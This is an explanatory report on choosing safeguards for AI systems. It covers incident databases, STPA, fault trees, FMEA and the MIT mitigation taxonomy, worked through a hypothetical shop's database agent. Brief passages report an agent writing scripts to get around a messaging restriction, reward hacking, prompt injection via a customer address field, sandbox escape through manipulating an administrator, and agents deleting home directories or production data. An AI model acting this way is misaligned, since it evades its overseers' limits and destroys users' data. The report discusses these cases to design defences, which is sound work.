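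| Suggested cause | Safeguard it would favour | What the safeguard would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The training text lacked the colloquial word | More colloquial Arabic in the training data | Mistakes with words that the data does contain |
| The software changed or dropped a letter and translated a similar-looking word | A warning whenever the software guesses at an unfamiliar spelling | Mistakes with words it recognises |
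| Facebook translated the Arabic into English first, then into Hebrew | Direct translation from Arabic to Hebrew | The English version, which was also wrong |
| The software chose a rare dictionary sense, "to attack by morning" | Tests on everyday greetings before each release | Phrases that nobody thought to test |

Some of these explanations are weaker than others. Translating through English might explain how "hurt" became "attack", but not how a greeting became "hurt". Readers who thought the software had altered a letter disagreed about which word resulted. One candidate meant "slaughter", which is stronger than the translation Facebook produced, while another could mean "hurt". Only Facebook could have settled the matter, by checking what its system did with the caption.

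A team that had to act without knowing the cause would do better to choose safeguards that work under all four explanations. The translation software could double-check any translation that contains a threat, for example by translating it back into Arabic and comparing the result with the original. No Arabic-speaking officer read this post before the arrest. If the police used software to review posts, that software could hold back a machine-translated post as evidence until an Arabic speaker had confirmed its meaning.

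Facebook's scale is another reason not to rely only on better training. Facebook was automatically translating about 4.5 billion posts a day, according to Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated "Good morning" as "Attack them"*. If one in a million of those translations had turned an innocent remark into a threat, the system would have produced 4,500 false threats a day.

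### How far to trust the labels

Searching for similar incidents can mislead annotators as well as help them. The two incidents retrieved for the Facebook case both involved prejudice in translations, which may have made "Distributional Bias" seem more likely than it would have from the caption alone. Once the new label is in the database, it can influence the next annotator who looks up translation failures. A wrong guess could spread this way, and the growing number of matching labels would look like confirmation. Annotators can guard against this by reading the comments on earlier labels and giving little weight to labels that nobody outside the database has confirmed.

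The taxonomy marks failures as known or potential, and the labels that would be most useful for choosing a safeguard tend to be the least certain. By July 2026, the most common known failure was "Generalization Failure", with 68 incidents, followed by "Unsafe Exposure or Access" with 47. The most common potential failure was "Limited Dataset", with 26, and the list also included "Underfitting", where a model fails to learn even the patterns in its training data. An outsider can often see that a system handled an unfamiliar situation badly, which may be enough to call a generalisation failure known, but establishing that the dataset was too small usually requires access to it.

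Better records would help investigators identify causes that a journalist is unlikely to discover from a chatbot's replies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that investigators with more information could determine, for example, whether a developer's instructions to human raters had biased the feedback used in training.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) gives an idea of what press reports leave out. It covers 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components and excludes any without a documented root cause analysis. Of these, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies' anonymised reports. Two researchers coded each incident independently, and the team sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes by where in the system the failure began.

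One of these modes, a cascade of timeouts that began when a connected service failed to respond in time, accounted for 6.7% of incidents. Another, in which systems got stuck in endless retries or loops, accounted for 6.0%. A customer would see only a chatbot that had stopped working. Remedies such as a limit on retries are specific to these faults and would not help a model with too little training data. The sample can't show how common such causes are among public incidents, because many of its cases were engineering faults that would never make the news. It does show that engineers can choose safeguards much more precisely when they have the system's own records.

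Labels tied to a technology also go out of date, which is a problem for any catalogue. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a taxonomy based on technologies from before the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, would now put most incidents under "other". GMF's open list avoids this, but the label "transformer" fits almost every new system, so it is not much more useful than "other". It could apply equally to a chatbot that invents a refund policy and an agent that deletes a customer's files.

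The existing labels reflect the incidents that annotators have labelled so far. "Visual Object Detection" is the most common known technology, with 74 incidents, and autonomous driving is the most common known goal, with 37, about twice as many as chatbots. A developer who prioritised safeguards by these counts would spend much of the budget on image recognition. The labels are more useful for finding relevant cases. According to Paeth and colleagues, the database's "Risk Checklists" use them to let a developer look up incidents by a system's goal, method and possible failures.

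### Harm without a technical failure

Some incidents have no technical cause to infer. Paeth and colleagues mention deepfakes, where someone uses a working system to deceive, and conclude that annotators need not apply GMF to such cases. In CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Mia Hoffmann uses the same database to study the whole chain of events between a system's deployment and the harm.

Hoffmann first derived six "mechanisms of harm" from CSET's earlier in-depth study of more than 200 incidents. Those incidents were not a random sample, and the database had since grown by over half, so she then checked the mechanisms against 200 incidents chosen at random.

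Three of the mechanisms are intentional: a developer builds a system to do harm, a user misuses a system built for something else, or an attacker compromises a system. In the other three, nobody intends the harm. The AI may make an error, the people supervising it may fail to correct one, or a system that works as intended may do damage because it doesn't suit the setting where it is deployed. Hoffmann calls this last mechanism integration harm.

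AI failure was the most common mechanism, linked to 89 of the 200 incidents. GMF would be less useful for many of the other 111, although some attacks also exploit technical weaknesses. The proportions only roughly reflect incidents outside the database, because journalists favour striking stories and probably under-report integration harm. In 48 cases, the reports again gave too little detail for Hoffmann to tell whether somebody had misused an existing model or built one to do harm.

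She argues that measures aimed only at the model could neglect failures of oversight and integration. In the West Bank arrest, for example, the translation was wrong, but the police also acted without asking an Arabic speaker. A more extreme example comes from an English test that immigrants to the United Kingdom took to qualify for visas. The testing company used voice recognition to catch people who sat the test for others, and two staff members had to agree before the company declared a result invalid. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. The reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas.

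A more accurate model would have helped, but so would a simple alarm on the share of recordings flagged, which would have gone off almost at once. The alarm is a technical safeguard even though it leaves the model unchanged. Hoffmann's argument is therefore much stronger against relying on the model alone than against technical safeguards in the rest of the system. The same is true for driver-assistance systems that handed back control less than a second before a crash, where earlier warnings would be a technical change that gives the driver a realistic chance to take over.

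Integration harm is harder to prevent this way. Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire, in 2016. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and officers took longer to reach emergency callers. Hoffmann recommends an organisational measure, which is to assess such effects before deployment in consultation with the people affected. Software could hold back ShotSpotter alerts while emergency callers were waiting, but somebody would first have to notice that the alerts were taking officers away from those callers.

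## Hazard analysis: deriving safeguards from a model of failure

GMF annotators work back from a harm to a likely cause, while hazard analysis starts with a description of the system and identifies its possible failures. Engineers can do this analysis before the system is built, so they can choose safeguards before the first incident.

### Accidents as failures of control

In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander's software switched off its descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Sensors in the landing legs had given a false signal as the legs unfolded, and the software treated it as a touchdown. Such false signals are normal for this kind of sensor, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements. Leveson and Thomas (2018) use the crash in *STPA Handbook* to show that a system can destroy itself even when every part does what its designers specified.

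Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a general account of accidents, around such cases. It treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, sends commands to a process and gets feedback about the results. It chooses its commands using a "process model", its picture of the process's state. Accidents happen when the commands fail to keep the system within safe limits. A broken part can cause that, but so can late commands, missing feedback or a wrong process model, as when the lander's software registered a landing in mid-air.

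AI agents can fail this way too. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a calendar agent that moves a work meeting because its user has a medical appointment, then emails the user's colleagues the reason. This happens even though both tools work correctly and there is no attacker.

### An agent with write access to a database

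System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for applying STAMP to a design. Suppose the online shop gives an agent write access to its customer database so that the agent can merge duplicate accounts. An engineer assigns the agent its tasks.

The analysts first list the losses, which are outcomes that anyone with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. Doshi and colleagues suggest asking what each group values and restating each answer as a loss. Here the losses might be the permanent loss of customer records, the exposure of private data, and orders that never arrive.

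The next step is to identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Designers must be able to influence a hazard. A release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant qualifies because engineers can prevent it, while the wind is an outside condition they can't control. One hazard for the shop is that information it needs is missing from the live database or recorded there incorrectly. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming causes at this stage. Wording the hazard as "the agent misreads its task" would draw attention away from other possible causes of damage to the records.

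The third step is to draw the control structure. The engineer is at the top, assigns tasks to the agent and can stop it. The agent is below and sends commands to the database. Feedback goes from the database to the agent and from the agent to the engineer. The drawing already shows a weakness, because the engineer learns about the database only from the agent's reports and will be misinformed if the agent is wrong about what it has done.

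The analysts then take each command and look for situations in which it would be unsafe. There are four kinds of unsafe control action, illustrated here with the agent's delete command:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent leaves a duplicate in place after a merge, and the next order goes to the customer's old address |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The agent deletes the records of active customers |
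| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes the old record before copying its order history to the new one |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent goes on deleting after it has removed the last duplicate |

Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds "provably complete", but this covers only the ways a command can be wrong. Analysts still have to think of the situations in which a command would be wrong. They also have to examine the engineer's commands, including an order to stop that comes too late.

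The fifth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe command might occur, or why a safe command might go wrong on its way to the database. The agent could have an inaccurate model of the database, a poor method for deciding what to delete, or bad input from elsewhere. Finally, the analysts turn the unsafe actions and scenarios into safety constraints, which are rules the system must satisfy, and choose a safeguard to enforce each one.

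| Loss scenario | Safety constraint | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the live database for the test copy because both have the same name | Work on the test copy must not affect live records | Separate logins, with the test login unable to reach the live database |
| The task is to "clean up old accounts", and the agent includes everyone who has not ordered for a year | The agent must delete only records that staff have chosen | A dry run that lists the records without changing them, after which the database accepts deletions only from the list the engineer approved |
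| A customer has typed an instruction into an address field, and the agent follows it | Text in a record must not trigger a deletion | The same approved list |
| The agent deletes a record before copying its order history, or stops halfway | No merge may remain half finished | The database carries out each merge as a single transaction, completing all of it or none |
| The engineer stops the agent, but commands already in the queue continue to run | A stop must take effect at the database | A stop button that cancels the queue and the agent's login |

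Some further safeguards limit the damage whatever its cause. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an office assistant can only "soft-delete" items, which hides them but keeps them recoverable, and it can't act on more than 100 at once. Both rules would suit the shop. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, adds staged execution, in which a change reaches a small part of the system first, and mechanisms for rolling it back. The shop could also keep its backups under a login that the agent doesn't have. That would bring its total to eight or nine safeguards before the agent had deleted anything, whereas a company whose agent wiped its production database in 2025 had to work some of them out afterwards.

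People who get too many confirmation requests stop reading them, so Doshi and colleagues sort rules into four groups: those that block an action, require it, allow it without asking, or allow it only after confirmation. For the shop's database, the rules would block permanent deletion, require that order history be copied, allow corrections to a phone number, and have the engineer confirm other deletions. Doshi and colleagues also want software outside the agent to enforce the rules. In a small formal model of their calendar agent, an automated search quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. Once they added the rules, it found none within the limits of the search. They have not yet built the software to enforce such rules on real agents.

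Interviews in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) show why prompt instructions are a poor substitute for technical controls. One developer described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents. The sub-agents ran out of room for their instructions, lost them, and deleted the user's home directory. A file system that refused the command would have prevented the deletion even after the sub-agents lost their instructions.

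Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, took the safety and security requirements from three sets of test tasks for agents, in customer service, cars and medicine, and found that fixed checks in ordinary software could enforce 74% of them. Of those, 95% needed only simple checks, such as refusing to cancel a flight that has already departed. When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. The checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and agents completed as many tasks as before or more, perhaps because a refused command prompted them to try something else. Better models also reduce violations. On one set of tasks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with violations from 52% to 20%. But when a command could erase a customer database, a check that rules out violations is much more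 reassuring than a low rate of them.

The 74% figure comes from agents with narrow jobs and a fixed set of tools. It would probably be lower for a general assistant with access to a whole computer, because it is much harder to say in advance what such an agent should never do.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree starts from a single loss and works down through the events that could produce it. *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends the method for finding the root causes of risks in AI systems.

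Suppose the shop permanently loses customer records. The agent must have deleted records the shop needed, and the backup must have failed to restore them, so an AND gate joins these two events. An OR gate joins the alternative causes of each event. The agent may have mistaken the live database for the test copy (A) or misread its task (B). The backup job may have stopped without anyone noticing (C), or the backup file may be corrupt (D).

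If the events are independent, the probabilities combine as follows:

AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With invented yearly probabilities of 2% for A and 3% for B, the chance of a bad deletion is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.94%. With 5% for C and 1% for D, the chance of a useless backup is 5.95%. Multiplying the two gives about 0.29%, or one permanent loss every 340 years.

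The first estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the agent's login also opens the backups, one mistaken clean-up could delete both copies. If every mistaken clean-up did so, the yearly risk would rise to at least 4.94%, about 17 times the first estimate. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. Leveson and Thomas give an example from aircraft batteries. The manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke from a faulty battery, but the battery fault cut off that system's power.

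Fault trees are more useful for checking a list of safeguards than for predicting how often an agent will fail. A minimal cut set is a combination of faults that causes the loss, but would not if any one of them were removed. The shop's tree has four: A with C, A with D, B with C, and B with D. A safeguard breaks a set by preventing or catching at least one of its faults, and a complete list must break every set. Separate logins for the live and test databases address A, so they break two sets. A weekly trial restore catches both C and D, so it breaks all four.

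If the agent's login gives access to the backups, A and B each become a cut set on their own. The trial restore breaks neither, because it shows only that the backup worked before the agent deleted it. The shop would have to move the backups to another login or have safeguards against both A and B. The same list of safeguards can therefore pass the test for one system and fail it for another that differs by a single permission.

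This check covers only the faults in the fault tree, so it leaves out any that nobody thought of. A safeguard can also count as breaking a cut set even if it misses the fault one time in ten. For a loss this serious, it would be sensible to require two independent safeguards for every cut set.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start with the parts of a system and ask how each could fail and what would follow. They usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

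Suppose the deletion of active customers' records scores 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection. The product is 90. Duplicates that the agent fails to merge might score 3, 6 and 5, for the same product. The method then gives the same priority to an event that could close the shop and to an annoyance.

The scores are only ranks. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times worse, so multiplying the scores can't properly trade severity against frequency. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores also produce only 120 different products, so ties are common. Analysts can avoid the worst results by dealing with the most severe failures first, whatever their product. American and German car industry bodies adopted a priority table along these lines in 2019.

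FMEA is a good way to make sure nobody forgets the backup job, but it is weaker where the danger comes from how the parts interact, as with the calendar agent. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that fault trees, FMEA and similar methods had found, and many more, at a lower cost. However, Leveson invented STPA, and their handbook doesn't include the data. Analysts can benefit from both approaches by using STPA to find the scenarios and a fault tree to check the resulting safeguards.

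### Hazard analysis of current AI systems

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an AI company that uses an agent that may not be trustworthy for its own research. He focused on the loss of confidential code and started from an existing sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). He traced four of the many unsafe control actions back to their causes.

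Only some of the causes were technical. A routine for clearing the agent's memory might have a bug, with no check that the memory was empty. The security team might notice a leak but delay the shutdown because research managers want to finish a project and the team lacks the authority to overrule them. A catalogue of technical safeguards could include a check after each reset to address the first problem. It could include an automatic shutdown for the second, but somebody would still have to stop the managers from disabling it.

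Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The safety case was also never meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it is weak evidence for STPA in particular. The best evidence he cites on the effort required comes from Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on a pilot study of service reliability. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, although the estimate was made in hindsight and concerns ordinary software services.

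Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents, in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they found that a valid order to stop the agent could arrive after the damage was done. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it ends, so a warning may come after the company has accepted the code.

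They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which looks for accidents that build up from ordinary variation in how people and systems work. In their model, one group of staff sets the agent's permissions, code review rules and alert thresholds. Over some months, exceptions to the permissions accumulate, somebody removes an alert that never catches anything, and reviewers have more code to check in the same time. Each change is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures, so several safeguards that looked independent weaken together. At the shop, an engineer might approve deletion lists without reading them in the same month that a colleague raises the 100-record limit.

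The team considered and rejected two other patterns, one because existing controls made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality problems. They have not confirmed that the remaining patterns occur in practice, and they expect other analysts to draw the control structure differently and find different hazards. Their most useful suggestion for a catalogue is to track whether safeguards still work, for example by counting permission exceptions and recording their age.

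Language models can do some of this work. Mylius (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, proposed using them to infer possible causes from incident reports. Analysts could then combine these causes across many incidents and arrange them as the branches of a fault tree. Like GMF annotators, a model can't extract a cause that the report doesn't contain. *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026) favours using AI to help analysts build fault trees, rather than to generate whole trees. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to propose loss scenarios and another to sort them, and warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

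*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that use language models for hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls, reports released with unresolved errors, and tampered system descriptions that steer the analysis. A shop that used a language model to write its own hazard analysis would need to guard against hidden instructions in the system description as well as in its address fields.

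### Failures specific to machine learning

Analysts using STPA ask why a controller might give an unsafe command. When the controller is a trained model, they need a theory of how trained models go wrong. An influential early one comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues whose main example is a cleaning robot. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) list the five problems from that paper in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. The robot might knock over a vase because its goal covers only dirt (negative side effects), or hide a mess to get credit for cleaning it (reward hacking). People might be unable to check enough of its work (scalable oversight). It might try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in a socket (safe exploration), or apply habits from an office to a factory where they are unsafe (distributional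 shift).

Most of these have since occurred in real use. The deleted home directory was a drastic side effect. Williams and Yampolskiy mention a video game AI in the AI Incident Database that exploited a bug to overpower human players, which is close to reward hacking. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* describes a related but more worrying case, in which an agent that was not allowed to broadcast messages spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and got around the restriction. "Generalization Failure", the most common known cause in GMF, largely corresponds to distributional shift. On oversight, Sidhu and colleagues describe human operators who must sort through growing volumes of alerts from automated monitors. Unsafe exploration is harder to find in incident records, probably because most deployed systems do little trial-and-error learning while in public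 use.

The 2016 list would have added failure modes to the shop's analysis. If the developer rewards the agent for each duplicate it removes, the agent may learn to merge the records of a father and son who share a name and address. A separate program could catch this by checking for different dates of birth before each merge. If the shop expands to a country where a few surnames are very common, an agent that worked well at home may start merging strangers' records, so the shop should return the agent to dry runs until staff have checked the results.

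A model of failure for a cleaning robot leaves out much of what a language-model agent can get wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes three groups of causes: factors in the system itself, factors in its context (such as text it reads), and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). An analyst can use these groups to come up with loss scenarios.

### Whether more safeguards make a system safer

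In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents whatever their operators do. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Adding a safeguard adds another part, with interactions of its own. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim infer that severe incidents with general-purpose AI are inevitable over time.

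Cases from older industries support Perrow. Williams and Yampolskiy recount that at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and confused the operators. Airliners have a safeguard that prevents pilots from reversing engine thrust in the air. When a Tupolev landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, its switches did not register the weight on the wheels, so the safeguard kept the reversers locked. The pilots, expecting reverse thrust, applied high power, which drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment. In flight tests that NASA reported in 1988, the software problems came from the part added to protect against software errors, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

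One reply to Perrow's theory is that some organisations run dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents. Researchers of these "high reliability" organisations credit redundancy, constant training, and a shared commitment to safety that lets staff on the spot make their own decisions. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two views. An accident that is inevitable in the long run may not matter if the system is retired first. But while nothing goes wrong, practice drifts away from written procedure, leaving the organisation unprepared when an emergency demands close coordination. On this account, Perrow's theory describes what happens once good habits have lapsed. Carlucci and colleagues predict a similar loosening for coding agents.

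In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that disasters are mostly unforeseeable products of complexity. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the seals on the Challenger space shuttle could fail in the cold, but the organisation did not act on it. If that is typical, a longer list of hazards will help little where nobody has the authority or the incentive to respond. Kroll and colleagues are therefore sceptical of filters, guardrails and other technical fixes when developers treat them as sufficient, but they see value in designs that remove a hazard instead of controlling it.

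This last point also answers part of Perrow's objection, because not every safeguard adds complexity. A second AI model that watches the shop's agent is one more component that can make errors, time out or send the engineer too many alerts, but removing the agent's permission to permanently delete records makes the system simpler. If the shop needs to clear out old records, a short program that staff have tested can erase the soft-deleted ones after 30 days.

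## The MIT mitigation taxonomy: compiling measures that others have proposed

A hazard analysis applies to one system, and engineers must redo much of it for the next. The collection Saeri and colleagues compiled from thirteen frameworks covers AI risk in general. The team, mostly at MIT or the University of Queensland, released a draft taxonomy in July 2025 and a fuller paper that December. They also put the 831 measures behind the taxonomy in a public database.

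### Choosing the documents

The team started with documents they already knew, followed up the references, and looked for work by prominent authors and organisations. They did not search the literature systematically. A document qualified if it appeared between 2023 and 2025 and contained a framework or other structured list of mitigations. The thirteen they chose include government guidance, surveys of experts, a scorecard of AI companies, a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed.

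Some documents contributed many more measures than others. The US standards agency NIST supplied 203 measures and the British government 170, together 45% of the database, while the Californian bill supplied ten. Agreement among the documents is also weaker evidence because of how the team found them. Documents that cite each other tend to share ideas, so a measure that appears in ten of them may come from a single proposal.

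The team had planned to rely heavily on language models to extract the measures. The models they tried in 2025, including Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, missed some measures, merged others and occasionally invented some, so people went back through the documents by hand. The models were more useful for suggesting a category for each measure, because a person reviewed every suggestion. Newer models may well do better at both tasks.

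### Sorting the measures

The team grouped the measures from four of the documents and tried five ways of organising them. The choice changes how a measure is classified. For example, the online shop holds large refunds until a member of staff releases them. A scheme based on the stages of risk management would put this hold under reducing risks, rather than identifying or assessing them. One based on the life of a system would put it under deployment, one based on who acts would put it among the shop's duties rather than the model developer's, and one based on risk would put it under fraud. Separating technical measures from social ones would split it in two, since software holds the payment and a person approves it.

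Sorting the measures by risk would have been hard, though a shop that has just lost money to fraud would probably prefer it. Four of the thirteen documents don't say which risks their measures address, and two only imply it. The team instead combined stages in the system's life with a division between technical and social measures, because this accommodated the most measures. They classified the measures they had, changed the categories to fit those left over, and tested the result on another document. After three rounds they had four categories with 23 subcategories. In the July draft, Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that including so many kinds of measure made the taxonomy somewhat less coherent.

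The largest category is operational processes, with 295 measures. Governance and oversight has 248, transparency and accountability has 171, and technical and security has only 101.

The remaining 16 measures did not fit for several reasons. "Safety-first culture" describes a condition of an organisation more than an action. "Apply lifecycle risk controls" covers audits, adversarial testing and staged release, so it belongs in several places at once. But one measure, training a model so that malicious users would find it too costly to modify, is plainly a technical safeguard. The paper doesn't explain why this did not fit under "model safety engineering", which includes protection against exploitation. A very similar measure from the same source, tamper-resistant safeguards for models with public weights, is not among the 16. A written rule for borderline cases might have prevented this inconsistency,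 whereas more categories would not have.

### Counting the technical safeguards

The technical category contains 12% of the measures. It excludes many safeguards that operate in software, because the team placed monitoring, access control and rollback under operational processes.

| Category | Subcategory | Measures | Documents | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Model and infrastructure security | 32 | 11 | Multi-factor login, background checks on staff |
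| Technical | Model alignment | 9 | 5 | Training on human feedback |
| Technical | Model safety engineering | 38 | 7 | Input and output filters, unlearning |
| Technical | Content safety controls | 22 | 6 | Watermarks on AI-generated images |
| Operational | Data governance | 57 | 7 | Filtering harmful content out of training data |
| Operational | Access management | 23 | 7 | Access only through the developer's servers, acceptable use policies |
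| Operational | Staged deployment | 8 | 5 | Gradual expansion of the user base |
| Operational | Post-deployment monitoring | 50 | 9 | Automated misuse detection, periodic impact reports |
| Operational | Incident response and recovery | 30 | 9 | Emergency shutdown and rollback, safety drills |

Adding the five operational subcategories would raise the total from 101 to 269, or 32% of the database. That would overcount technical safeguards, because these subcategories also contain use policies, drills and reports that no software enforces. The technical category also includes organisational measures, such as background checks on staff, which the taxonomy gives as an example under conflict-of-interest protections too. The share of technical safeguards is therefore probably well below a third, but determining it would require rereading the individual entries.

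Anyone who looked only at the taxonomy's technical category would miss two of the five measures on Manheim's short list. That category includes training on human feedback, under alignment, and model editing and query filters, under safety engineering. The other two are removing training data, which is under data governance, and shutdown, which is under incident response.

The limits on what the shop's agent can do are harder to place. Safety engineering, which covers constraints on a model's behaviour, is probably the closest fit. Access management concerns the people who use an AI system, not the tools and records that the system can use.

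### Mentions and evidence

Saeri and colleagues warn that the number of times a measure appears doesn't show how important it is or how many organisations use it. Similar proposals from different documents count separately, and a document that splits one recommendation into ten adds ten to the total. Counting documents instead of measures can reverse the ranking of categories. Safety engineering has more measures than infrastructure security but appears in fewer documents (7 compared with 11).

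All thirteen documents discuss risk management, which accounts for 125 measures, but the term may be poorly understood. In a 2023 survey of experts by Schuett and colleagues, one of the thirteen documents, 26% answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, more than for any other practice. Alignment accounts for only nine measures, although the July draft calls it fundamentally important for catastrophic risks. The choice of documents may explain the low count, since frameworks for managing organisations tend to include little about how to train a model.

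Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, built a framework of more than 100 controls partly on the MIT taxonomy, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us*. Credo AI's head of AI, Ian Eisenberg, is also the lead author of one of the taxonomy's thirteen original documents, and that document supplied 42 measures. A future survey that included both the taxonomy and Credo AI's framework could count some of the same measures again, even if nobody had tested them in the meantime.

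The taxonomy does not assess whether a measure works, what it costs or how it interacts with others, any of which can determine whether a safeguard is worth having. For example, it lists unlearning and data filtering but does not mention that the effect of circuit breaking can wear off after harmless retraining, as it did in *Deep Ignorance*.

Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, show one way to add some of the missing evidence. They reviewed 100 studies of AI systems that affect people under 18, sorted the protective measures into MIT's 23 subcategories, and recorded whether researchers had only proposed each measure, had built it, or had evaluated it. For most risks, they found only proposals. Researchers had built few of the measures and evaluated fewer still, and the evaluations often measured technical performance rather than whether the measure protected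 anyone. Safeguards in commercial products may be further along, because 71 of the studies came from a single academic conference on human–computer interaction. Labelling measures by stage takes little work and keeps readers from mistaking an untested idea for an established safeguard.

The July 2025 draft announced a systematic review, with a revised taxonomy to follow. In February 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* still reported 831 measures from 13 documents and called the taxonomy a draft. The initiative listed the taxonomy among its continuing projects that November. No finished review seems to have appeared, although a separate project has used incident reports to extend the taxonomy.

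### From a source of risk to a measure

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), one of the thirteen documents, catalogues 83 measures for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. It lists them alongside about 110 "risk sources", which are things that can give rise to risk alone or in combination. The MIT team praised this pairing as a promising way to match measures to risks. But they recorded only an identifier, a name and a description for each measure, so their database preserves the pairing only where a description mentions the risk.

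Gipiškis and colleagues wrote the catalogue for people who draft safety standards, particularly under the EU's AI Act, and put the entries in the public domain so that anyone could copy them. Manheim gave feedback on an early draft. Each entry describes a measure but deliberately omits when to use it. The team mark 15 measures as experimental, which gives readers a rough idea of how mature each measure is.

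Many of the 83 entries are not technical safeguards. They include audits, risk matrices and STPA, a method for finding safeguards. One entry, disagreement between developers about how to release their models, is labelled as a measure but describes a risk.

The cybersecurity section has one of the clearest pairings. The risk source is unintended outbound communication, where an AI system with broad network access for looking things up may also send data out. According to the entry, this can happen when nobody has restricted the system to an approved list of channels. It might then leak confidential data, send unwanted emails or order goods.

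The corresponding measure is least privilege, under which the operator allows a system only the network connections, programs, data and actions that its job requires. A firewall, a virtual machine or, in extreme cases, a computer with no network connection can enforce these limits. Gipiškis and colleagues also list sandboxing, which isolates a system while its developers build and test it. Another risk source is that the system may escape the sandbox through a software or hardware flaw, or by manipulating an administrator.

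The shop's database agent might need a connection only to the database. If the shop blocked all others, an instruction hidden in an address field could not make the agent email customer records to a stranger. The pairing is enough to show this, because the measure removes a condition that the risk source depends on, but it doesn't show how reliably the measure works in practice or whether it blocks every route to the same harm. The calendar agent that Doshi and colleagues describe revealed a medical appointment through an email tool it needed for its job, so the approved list would have included that tool. The catalogue also doesn't report a test of the pairing, and one of the two works it cites for least privilege is a good-practice guide from OWASP, a software security organisation.

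Readers have to find most of these links themselves, through shared headings and similar wording. This is fairly easy in the cybersecurity section. The section on attacks, however, lists risk sources such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training) and hidden backdoors, but no measures. Relevant measures, such as adversarial training and input filtering, are elsewhere in the catalogue.

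Where the catalogue also covers the weaknesses of a measure, it is more useful than a plain list of safeguards:

| Risk source | Measure | How the measure can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs designed to fool a model, such as a sticker on a stop sign | Adversarial training, which teaches the model the right response to such inputs | Robustness to new inputs can fall as training continues |
| The same inputs | A certificate that the model withstands changes up to a certain size (experimental) | An attacker who knows the limit can aim just outside it |
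| Outputs too difficult for people to evaluate | A second AI model that evaluates them (experimental) | The evaluator may prefer longer answers, and a model trained on its scores may learn to exploit this |

An engineer could add the last column to a fault tree. For example, if the shop used a second model to check its agent's merges, both models might misread the same record, which would be a common-cause failure.

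## The AI Risk Response Taxonomy: what incident reports say was done

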